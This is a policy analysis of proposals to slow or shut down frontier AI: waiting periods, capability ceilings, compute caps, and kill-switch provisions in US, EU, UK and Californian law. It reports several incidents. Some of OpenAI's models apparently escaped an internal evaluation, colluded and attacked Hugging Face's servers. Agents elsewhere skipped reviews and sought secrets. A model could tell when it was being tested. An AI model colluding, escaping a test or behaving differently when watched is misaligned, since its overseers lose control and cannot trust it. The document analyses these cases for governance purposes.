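The last option, which the group considers the best in theory, limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law might require it to stay below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Companies could progress faster if they showed that their methods were safe, or choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient. But such estimates are subjective, and Lifland and colleagues accept that an incompetent or malicious government could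 abuse them more easily than a rule about percentages.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposed speed limit, from November, also imposes a waiting period on new models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the initial period as 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that period, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time.

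A waiting period limits how often AI models can help build their successors. If each model must wait 90 days before it helps, this process can produce at most about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, and the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest would allow one or two. The rule would therefore have little effect while a new generation takes a year to build, but much more if AI cut that to a few weeks, which is the case Amodei worries about. It would not limit the size of each improvement, and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

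The plan's weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable", which appears in the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A developer could avoid the wait indefinitely by making many small improvements, none of them significant. To prevent this, an agency would need to compare each model with one from a fixed earlier date rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Amodei has a separate proposal for controlling the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. UA.News reports that he considered two versions, one limiting the compute that companies devote to greater capability and one blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second. An agency would set the thresholds and the safety requirements. Diario TI notes that Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds in his essay. A developer could keep training up to the threshold,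 and beyond it once the agency was satisfied.

Hot Air, which is hostile to Anthropic, objects that such a law would bind only American companies. It cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. This argument is stronger the more Chinese developers rely on copying. If they are already as close as the index suggests, they will soon have little left to copy, and a long American slowdown would depend on China agreeing to one too.

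### OpenAI's moving ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still call it imperative to build smarter AI, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with proof that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

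How much the ceiling slows AI depends on how fast somebody raises it. If it rises whenever a developer is ready for the next model, it has no effect, and if it never rises, it permanently bans anything above it. Altman and Brockman name no regulator and no penalty, according to UA.News. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, with the sign reversed. A lower score is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers could use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

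According to Pachocki's figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's own code. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences in the score can therefore matter a great deal, so a limit would have to be precise.

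That precision is hard to achieve across companies because, as Pachocki acknowledges, developers use different training data and test on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, and that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date. An outside body could give every model the same test, but it would have to keep the test text out of every developer's training data.

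### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap on compute avoids these disputes because an operation is much the same at every company. But developers learn to do more with each operation. Using models released between 2012 and 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. A cap of 10^27 operations would hold for much longer if the halving time were 14 months than if it were five.

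| Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain in efficiency per year | Time until a run at the cap matches one ten times larger with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 47 months |

An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, attributes about half of five years' progress to software, defined as everything except compute. Compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year in that period, so an equal contribution from software would also be about fourfold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range.

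Gains may be faster now. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If training methods improved at twice Epoch AI's central rate, for example, a training run at the cap would match one ten times larger done 13 months earlier.

A cap that counts only pretraining would miss progress made afterwards, and so would a limit on perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The company's models improved enormously in that time, almost entirely through later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Perplexity does reflect better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. To catch both kinds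 of progress, a regulator would also need to test what the finished model can do, which is possible only after the developer has built it.

Aguirre's design partly allows for this. It counts later training toward the total and limits the speed at which a model runs, although a model could reason for longer without exceeding that speed. His proposed agency could also lower the cap as algorithms improved. If they improved at Epoch AI's central rate, the agency would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to 10^26 after 27 months and to 10^25 after 53 to keep the same level of capability out of reach. Each reduction would bring more developers under the prohibition. Hot Air already argues that 10^25 is too low even to define frontier models, and claims without a source that the largest runs now use about 10^27.

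How much the loosening matters depends on what the cap is for. A slowdown can buy time for alignment research or better laws, and one country can start it with ordinary regulation. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A cap that holds for two years would serve that purpose. It would fail as a long-term moratorium, which is supposed to prevent superintelligence altogether. Such a moratorium would need agreement between the major powers and would have to keep up with every cheaper way of building AI.

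A measure that slows AI development can also become one that stops it, without any change in its wording. If an agency under Amodei's plan set safety requirements that no developer could meet, work above the threshold would stop as completely as under a ban, though developers could still apply. Some of his critics want an explicit ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

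## Shutdown: what legal texts say must stop

A shutdown order has to specify which stages of the work it stops. Four texts show how lawmakers have dealt with this since 2024: the European Union's AI Act, which is the only one in force; a Californian bill; a proposed amendment to a British bill; and a bill in the US Congress.

### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, is the only one of the four that defines a shutdown. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with limited fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. The definition covered internal as well as public use because it depended on who controlled the model rather than who had access to it.

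The duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded, a requirement that developers of open models had worried about.

Developers would have had to build the ability to carry out a full shutdown before training began, and to describe in advance when they would use it. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off the chips a customer used to train or run models.

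The definition set no duration, so a developer would have carried out a full shutdown whether it stopped everything for an afternoon or permanently. The word "full" described how much stopped. The bill did not require developers to delete or keep the weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut anything down.

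### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

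The Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law. A maker withdraws a faulty kettle by taking it off the shelves, and recalls it by getting it back from customers. Under the Act, a withdrawal is a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to systems that deployers (the organisations and people using them) already have. It aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

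These terms fit physical products better than AI. Someone who uses a model over the internet never holds a copy, so there is nothing to return, but the provider can disable the service. Once a model's weights are published, the provider can neither get the copies back nor disable them.

The definitions also refer to an "AI system", while Article 93 concerns a "model", which the Act treats as different. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Courts would probably apply the definitions to models anyway. But if another company had built a medical chatbot on a recalled model, it is unclear whether the recall would require that company to take its chatbot out of service.

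Neither withdrawal nor recall stops training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a provider could withdraw a model from Europe while still running it and training its successor elsewhere. The Act sets no time limit for a recall and no procedure for ending one. A provider that fixed the fault could presumably offer the model again, as manufacturers can with other repaired products.

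TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot, cites Article 55 of the Act as evidence that Europe prefers continuous risk management to a red button. This describes Article 55 fairly, but the piece leaves out Article 93, which comes closest to a red button of any provision in the four texts that is law.

### Britain's "last-resort powers"

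*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed regulations that let the British Secretary of State direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the clause as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). It covers AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", meaning that many people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use them. It also adds duties for the companies that provide these systems, whereas Sobel's version put duties only on data centres.

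Closing a data centre stops all the work done there, including training and any unrelated work. The clause did not require the minister to keep the unrelated work running.

However, the minister could act only in an emergency. An AI system must have caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer network, and the compromise must pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. A training run that looked dangerous but had not yet compromised a network would not qualify.

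The clause is also the only one of the four texts that sets conditions for restarting. Before resuming, an operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The shutdown is therefore closer to a deferral that ends when those conditions are met. Its weakness is that the clause left the details to later regulations, including who would decide whether the measures were good enough.

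Clement-Jones separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, make providers suspend or restrict a frontier system that failed its safety standards. The power would apply to the system's provision and deployment, so training could continue.

The government had rejected the kill switch by September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available or was developed elsewhere. That is a good objection to using the power against dangerous AI in general, but Clement-Jones had a narrower purpose. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him as wanting to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. Closing a British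 data centre would help if the system was running there, whatever other countries did, but the minister could do nothing about a system running abroad.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced in October a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider changes to the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers proposed an amendment on 19 October to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as giving very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. These accounts mention no power to shut anything down. A written submission to UK Parliament had already criticised the Bill for lacking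 an adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems.

The Bill had not become law at the start of December. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) dated a major vote to 24 November, and a week later ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming".

### The US kill switch bill

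The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has the most detailed list of what must stop. According to the U.S. House record, it was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the introduced version may differ in places.

Subsection (b) of the draft requires a large AI company to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend access for particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and "shut down" the technology. The Secretary of Homeland Security must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures, from throttling and disabling single capabilities to suspending or shutting down the whole technology. The measures also include moving whatever depends on the technology to a backup or an earlier version.

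The draft bill lists throttling only among the measures that the Secretary must consider, though the bill's supporters make it sound more like a requirement. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* quotes a range from "initial slow down to a full shutdown". If the final rules left throttling out, a company could comply without being able to slow its systems down. An emergency order could still call for throttling, since it can require any proportionate action, but the company might have no means of doing it.

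Subsection (g) defines nine terms, including "affiliate" and "small business concern", but none of the kinds of stop. The omission matters most for "shut down". Courts usually assume that each item in a list adds something, so shutting a system down should mean more than stopping inference and ending user access. But once a model answers no requests from customers or staff, little is left to stop. Shutting down could also cover further training of the same model, the software that turns it into an agent, or stored copies. A company and the department could disagree about this during an emergency, while the company faced fines of up to $20 million a day.

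The fallback to an earlier version implies that the company could shut down one version and keep its predecessor running. That makes sense if the latest update introduced the fault. But if the fault is in a pretrained base that both versions share, the faulty base would keep running after the shutdown. SB 1047 addressed this by making a shutdown cover every derivative that the developer controlled.

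The bill does not list training as something to stop. The closest provision is the throttling of "compute allocation", which could affect further training of a model already covered. An order against one model would not prevent the company from training its successor on the same chips.

The company would also carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The department would use audits and inspections afterwards to check that the company had obeyed.

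Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

| | SB 1047 (California) | AI Act (EU) | Last-resort powers (UK, Lords version) | H.R. 9917 (US) |
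|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops | Outside the power | Stops if the data centre closes | Not mentioned |
| Running the model | Stops wherever the developer controls the model | A recall can disable use | Stops | Stops |
| User access | Ends with the model | Provider restricts, withdraws or recalls | Ends with the system | Ends for everyone, or for particular accounts |
| Copies and derivatives | Included if the developer controls them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; an earlier version may take over |
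| Weights | Not mentioned | A recall can mean return to the provider | Not mentioned | Company must preserve them |
| Hardware | Cluster operators must be able to cut off a customer's chips | Not mentioned | Whole data centres | Throttling of compute, if the rules require it |
| Duration | None set | None set | None set | None set |
| Restart | No procedure | No procedure | After incident reporting and preventive measures | No procedure |
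| Status, early December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force; power available since August 2026 | Rejected by the government | In committee |

### Preserved weights and orders with no end

After an emergency order under H.R. 9917, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of how the system behaved). Every shutdown under the bill is therefore arguably a deferral in legal terms, because a company that still has the weights can load them again.

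Weights alone are not enough to resume, though. Larch could have kept all of its own and still lacked the chips and staff.

The requirement to preserve the weights also seems intended to protect evidence. The bill pairs the weights with telemetry, and investigators would need both to work out what had happened. Officials then verify compliance, by forensic review if necessary. Keeping the weights as evidence doesn't establish when, or whether, the model will run again.

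A deferral has to end at some point, but H.R. 9917 sets no maximum term or review date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. The company has short periods at the start to contest the order. If it repaired the fault three months later, the bill would give it no way to request permission to restart. The Secretary could presumably still withdraw the order, since US agencies can generally revoke their own orders, but would not have to consider doing so.

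To issue an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". That will still be true after the company has made the model safe, so the order does not lapse when the danger passes.

The best argument for an implied end to the order is that the action must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. A year later the incident is no longer immediate, so the company's lawyers could argue that a full shutdown has become disproportionate. The government could reply that proportionality applies only when the order is made. The draft supports the government's reply somewhat better, because it mentions proportionality only in the sentence about what the Secretary may order.

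The weights requirement rules out one kind of permanent shutdown, destroying the model, at least while the duty to preserve it lasts (and the bill sets no end date for that duty either). But it does not turn a shutdown into a deferral. Even an order "suspending" a system would be a shutdown if the order had no end. A Secretary who wanted a real deferral could write a date or a list of repairs into the order, and Congress could require this by adding one sentence to the bill.

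### The Hugging Face breach as a test of scope

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that they intended it to address future incidents too. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays the criticism that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which suggests that it was not written in reaction to it. The timing may also explain why the bill fits the breach so badly.

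Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged 70,000 messages through a message board over several days, and that 700 of them carried out the attack.

H.R. 9917 covers a company only if it offers the technology to third parties. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), reports that OpenAI had not released the model behind the breach. According to Asianet Newsable, the sponsors' statement named GPT-5.6 Sol. If released and unreleased models were both involved, the Secretary might have been able to shut down the released model but not the unreleased one.

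Even a released model might fall outside the bill because of the revenue test. The company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this test would exclude a model that went on sale in 2026 until at least 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. The bill would therefore not cover the newest models during the months when people know least about them. A court could avoid this by reading "such technology" as the company's whole line of models, and the Secretary could change the definition by rule.

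The exclusion for testing is more debatable. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI described the breach as part of an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced exploits. OpenAI could therefore argue that everything the models did was part of a structured test.

The government has a good answer, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live servers, so an attack on them was arguably outside the test, even though it began in the test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment. A drafter could settle the question by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

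The models' goal is also disputed. The breach would most likely be classed as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it" had found vulnerabilities along the way. On that view, the models pursued the intended goal by unintended means. The bill also counts altering safety restrictions without permission as a loss of control, which fits an escape from a test well. But the bill lists this as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, so OpenAI could still rely on Thierer's argument.

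If the model was unreleased, the bill would probably not have applied, no matter how a court resolved the other two questions. Even if it had applied, an order to cut off customers would not have affected the research clusters where the models were running. OpenAI stopped much of that work itself. Companies would also have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, which supports Thierer's doubt that the government could use such a power quickly.

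The same definition can cover very minor incidents, since it sets no minimum harm for a loss of control. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes AI agents at his own company, HelmGuard, that changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and tried to fetch secrets from live systems. If the agents ran on a covered model, some of that could count as changing operational rules without authorisation. The proportionality requirement would then be the main safeguard against a severe order over a skipped code review.

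The other texts would have applied to the breach differently. SB 1047's full shutdown covered unreleased models, so OpenAI would have needed the ability to stop everything involved in the test, although its own protocol would have set out when to do so. The EU cannot withdraw or recall an unreleased model, because the model has never been on the market. The British clause could apply to an unreleased system running in a data centre, but only if the system had compromised an important network and created a catastrophic risk.

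### Pauses, moratoriums and the off switch

All these powers apply to particular systems or sites. Researchers who want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work everywhere use different terms. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, define two in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025). Their "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. It would make possible a "halt", a coordinated stop to frontier AI work that could be a short-term pause or a long-term moratorium.

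An off switch in this sense is therefore much larger than the kill switch in Lieu's bill, which lets a cooperative company disable its own system. The off switch has to work even on companies and countries that would rather continue. Governments could build it without having decided to use it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case for having the option when he told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake, MyJoyOnline reports.

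*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and David Abecassis, describes what this would take. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are, control the manufacture of new ones and monitor what existing chips are doing. They would also have to stop model weights from spreading and track research that could make dangerous AI easier to build. The four legal texts contain very little of this. SB 1047 gave cluster operators a role and the British clause could close data centres, but neither would have accounted for chips elsewhere.

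The longer a halt lasts, the more of the list it needs. Governments might be able to enforce a three-month pause by checking the few dozen largest data centres, since nobody can build a new chip industry in that time. For a ten-year moratorium, they would have to deal with new chip factories, stolen weights and cheaper training methods.

The British government's objection would apply fully to a country acting alone. TechRadar reports that Sobel also planned an AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", making Britain the first G7 country to do so. That bill would be a national moratorium, with a much wider aim than his emergency clause.

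Countries that built an off switch for short emergencies would also have most of what they needed for a permanent ban. Only the terms of their agreement would limit them to temporary shutdowns.

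## How a delay becomes a shutdown without a shutdown order

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months to review their safety. They never restarted. That summer parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last three German plants closed in April 2023. The three-month order was a proper deferral when the government announced it, because it had an end date and left the reactors intact.

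Opponents of a long AI pause cite the German case as a warning that a short pause may not stay short. They see three ways for a pause to become indefinite: a legislature can openly ban the technology, a government can keep extending a pause it meant to be temporary, or regulators can set rules so strict that nobody can comply. Their example of the third is nuclear energy in the United States, where building a reactor is legal but capacity has been almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

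Supporters of strict rules reply that if nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely, a ban on unsafe systems should last until somebody does, even if nobody can predict when. The agency that David Manheim proposed in 2023 would work this way. Their argument is a good defence of a restriction that a legislature has openly adopted, since people can dispute the reasons and a later vote can reverse it. But nobody ever has to justify a restriction that builds up from short extensions and unanswered applications, so the argument doesn't defend it.

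Some pauses in science have ended once a specific task was complete. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed them after writing safety rules. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017 once it had a new review procedure.

### Repeated renewal

An official renewing a hold asks whether another 60 days would be reasonable, but rarely whether 180 days would have been reasonable from the start. Officials also have an incentive to renew, because one who lifts a hold shortly before an accident takes the blame, while few people notice the harm from another two months of delay. Larch's hold reached 180 days in this way. A law that limits each hold to 60 days but allows any number of renewals does not limit the total length of the delay.

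Local governments have extended moratoriums on data centres. DeKalb County in Georgia, for example, imposed one in mid-2025 and extended it into 2026. Counties usually want the time to write planning rules, so when a moratorium ends depends on how fast officials work, and developers can do little to speed this up. The temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues suggest has the same weakness, because it would last until regulators had put other measures in place.

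Singapore held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022, then took applications again under stricter conditions. In 2023 it chose four proposals with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts. Developers meanwhile built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Singapore could approve data centres whenever it liked, so from its side this was a deferral. But a company that had planned a site there in 2019 had to wait three years and then compete for one of a few places, which was close to a refusal.

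Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Such a pause leaves existing sites running, so it affects AI developers later, when they need capacity that has not been built. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go much further and outlaw building any more AI computing power in the United States, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon.

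### End conditions nobody can meet

An authority can also keep a pause in force without renewing it, by setting a condition for ending it that no developer can meet. The condition may look modest when the authority writes it.

In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers stay below common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not specify the milestone, so nobody can yet tell whether the limits would delay further development or permanently ban it.

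The conditions for resuming work matter even more when one developer's failure also pauses work at others. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer pauses certain work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause related work when they hear of it. They then analyse the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only if they meet set conditions. If nobody could meet those conditions, one company's failure would end that line of work at all of them.

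Proof of safety is probably the hardest condition to meet. Many researchers worry that an advanced model could hide its intentions, and Astra could already tell about half the time that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and then stop. Unless researchers learn to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, a developer might spend decades trying to prove that its model is safe.

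*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to quantify this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory whose safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Nobody knows how productive such research is, so he starts from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calls the results a scenario rather than an estimate. To meet a risk limit of about 1.6% a month per company, the laboratory must reduce the danger from its most capable model by a factor of about 57.

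If the research is as productive as those judgements suggest, meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months, even with all the laboratory's computing devoted to safety. If the research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months. At a tenth of the productivity it takes more than 14 years, and if the research achieves nothing, the laboratory never meets the limit. A regulator who ordered a pause until the laboratory met this limit could not know in advance how long the pause would last.

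The terms of the pause also affect how soon it can end. Under Lifland and colleagues' pause, companies would have to use all their computing to serve customers. In Gan's model, this would halve the speed of safety research, because the laboratory would learn only from watching the models its customers use. The laboratory would then need about 94 months, nearly eight years, to make the 57-fold reduction. If it could move its idle research computing to safety work, it would need about 22 months. The end condition is the same in both cases, but few companies could wait eight years to resume.

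### Applications nobody decides

If developers need permission to act, an official can stop them by doing nothing. A refusal usually comes with reasons and can lead to an appeal, but a developer who is still waiting may have no decision to challenge.

Waiting for a US export licence for AI chips can be costly. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for sale in China under earlier export limits. In April 2025 US officials told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there, and that this requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Reuters reported on 1 August that turmoil in the Commerce Department had left thousands of export applications stuck there, and that the department had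 not issued the promised H20 licences.

Licences began to arrive later that month, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. This was partly because of the wait and partly because the Chinese authorities had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia lost nearly all of the business even though the United States never refused the licences.

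A licence also doesn't guarantee that chips will arrive soon. In 2026 the United States changed its policy to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase almost a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. But it adds that shipment timing was uncertain and would depend partly on manufacturing capacity that suppliers book long in advance. If a licence application takes three months and the supplier gives the buyer's place in the queue to someone else, the buyer may lose much more than three months.

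A deadline limits delay only if all the time counts towards it. US export regulations require the government to resolve a licence application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. But they don't count time spent on certain steps, such as checks on the buyer abroad and waiting for assurances from a foreign government, so an application can be pending for more than 90 days without missing the deadline.

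The same could happen to reviews of AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful US models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic*. Suppose a similar rule didn't count the days the reviewer spent waiting for the company to answer a question. The reviewer asks a question on day 29, the company takes three weeks to answer, and the reviewer immediately asks another. After five such questions and answers, 134 days have passed, but only 29 count toward the limit.

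Stopping the clock is justified because a company could otherwise answer slowly and let the deadline run out. A second, longer deadline that nothing can stop would deal with both problems.

### What a developer loses while it waits

A hold can end on its promised date and still shut a project down if the developer has lost something it needs and cannot replace. Customers, investors and researchers can all leave during the hold, and the company can't make its staff wait. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week a company holds back gives rivals time to release a better model and attract all three.

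Chips may be the hardest resource to get back after a hold. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes chip production as a binding constraint on AI computing in 2026 and says new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. So a developer that gives up its cluster during a hold will struggle to find another.

Keeping the cluster is expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them running for years. OpenAI expected to spend $137 million a day on computing in 2026. At that rate, a 60-day hold on everything would cost it about $8 billion. A large company might pay that to keep its chips, but Larch could not.

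A hold becomes a shutdown when the developer first loses something it needs to resume work. If Larch's cloud contract lapses after 70 days, a regulator that wants only a delay must decide by then or arrange for Larch to keep access to the chips.

Economic models can leave out this kind of loss. In one of Gan's policies, the laboratory spends a year on safety research and then repeats its planned development, serving no customers until month 30. He puts the cost at 13% of the value of five years' services, because the laboratory serves customers as usual from month 30. A real company with no sales for two and a half years might go out of business before then.

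### Holding one developer or all of them

As with a throttle, the damage from a hold depends on who else has to stop. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models (those with downloadable weights) trail the best closed ones by about four months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also describes the two as close and does not rule out open models moving ahead.

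Suppose a regulator puts one leading developer on hold while everyone else continues at the same pace. After two months, the developer is two months behind its closed rivals but still two months ahead of the best open models, which anyone can download. After four months, the open models match its best model. After six months, the length of Larch's hold, the developer is about two months behind the open models and six months behind the leading companies.

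Four months is therefore a rough limit on how long a company whose main product is access to a frontier model can last during a hold. It might last longer if it began with a lead over its closed rivals, had long contracts, or could keep improving its current model during the hold. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a company pausing alone could lose years of work. A short hold alone seems unlikely to cause so large a loss, but it could if the company's chips and staff also went elsewhere.

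Countries face a similar problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the US frontier since 2023. If the American lead is small, a pause has to include China, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues. But the United States might be able to pause alone for longer than seven months. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. It also estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, perhaps because the rival would have no new American models to copy.

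If all the leading developers stop and restart together, none of them falls behind the others. The pause delays the whole field, but later models can be delayed by much less than the length of the pause because of compute overhang, the growth in computing power while everyone waits.

Gan gives an exact formula for this. Suppose a milestone would arrive at time *t* without a pause. Research capacity grows at a constant rate *g*, and a pause of length *d* begins at time *z*. The milestone then arrives at a later time *T*, where

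e^(*gT*) = e^(*gt*) + e^(*gz*) × (e^(*gd*) − 1).

The last term is the research that the pause prevented. The developer has to make up that research later, when it has more capacity and so can do more each month.

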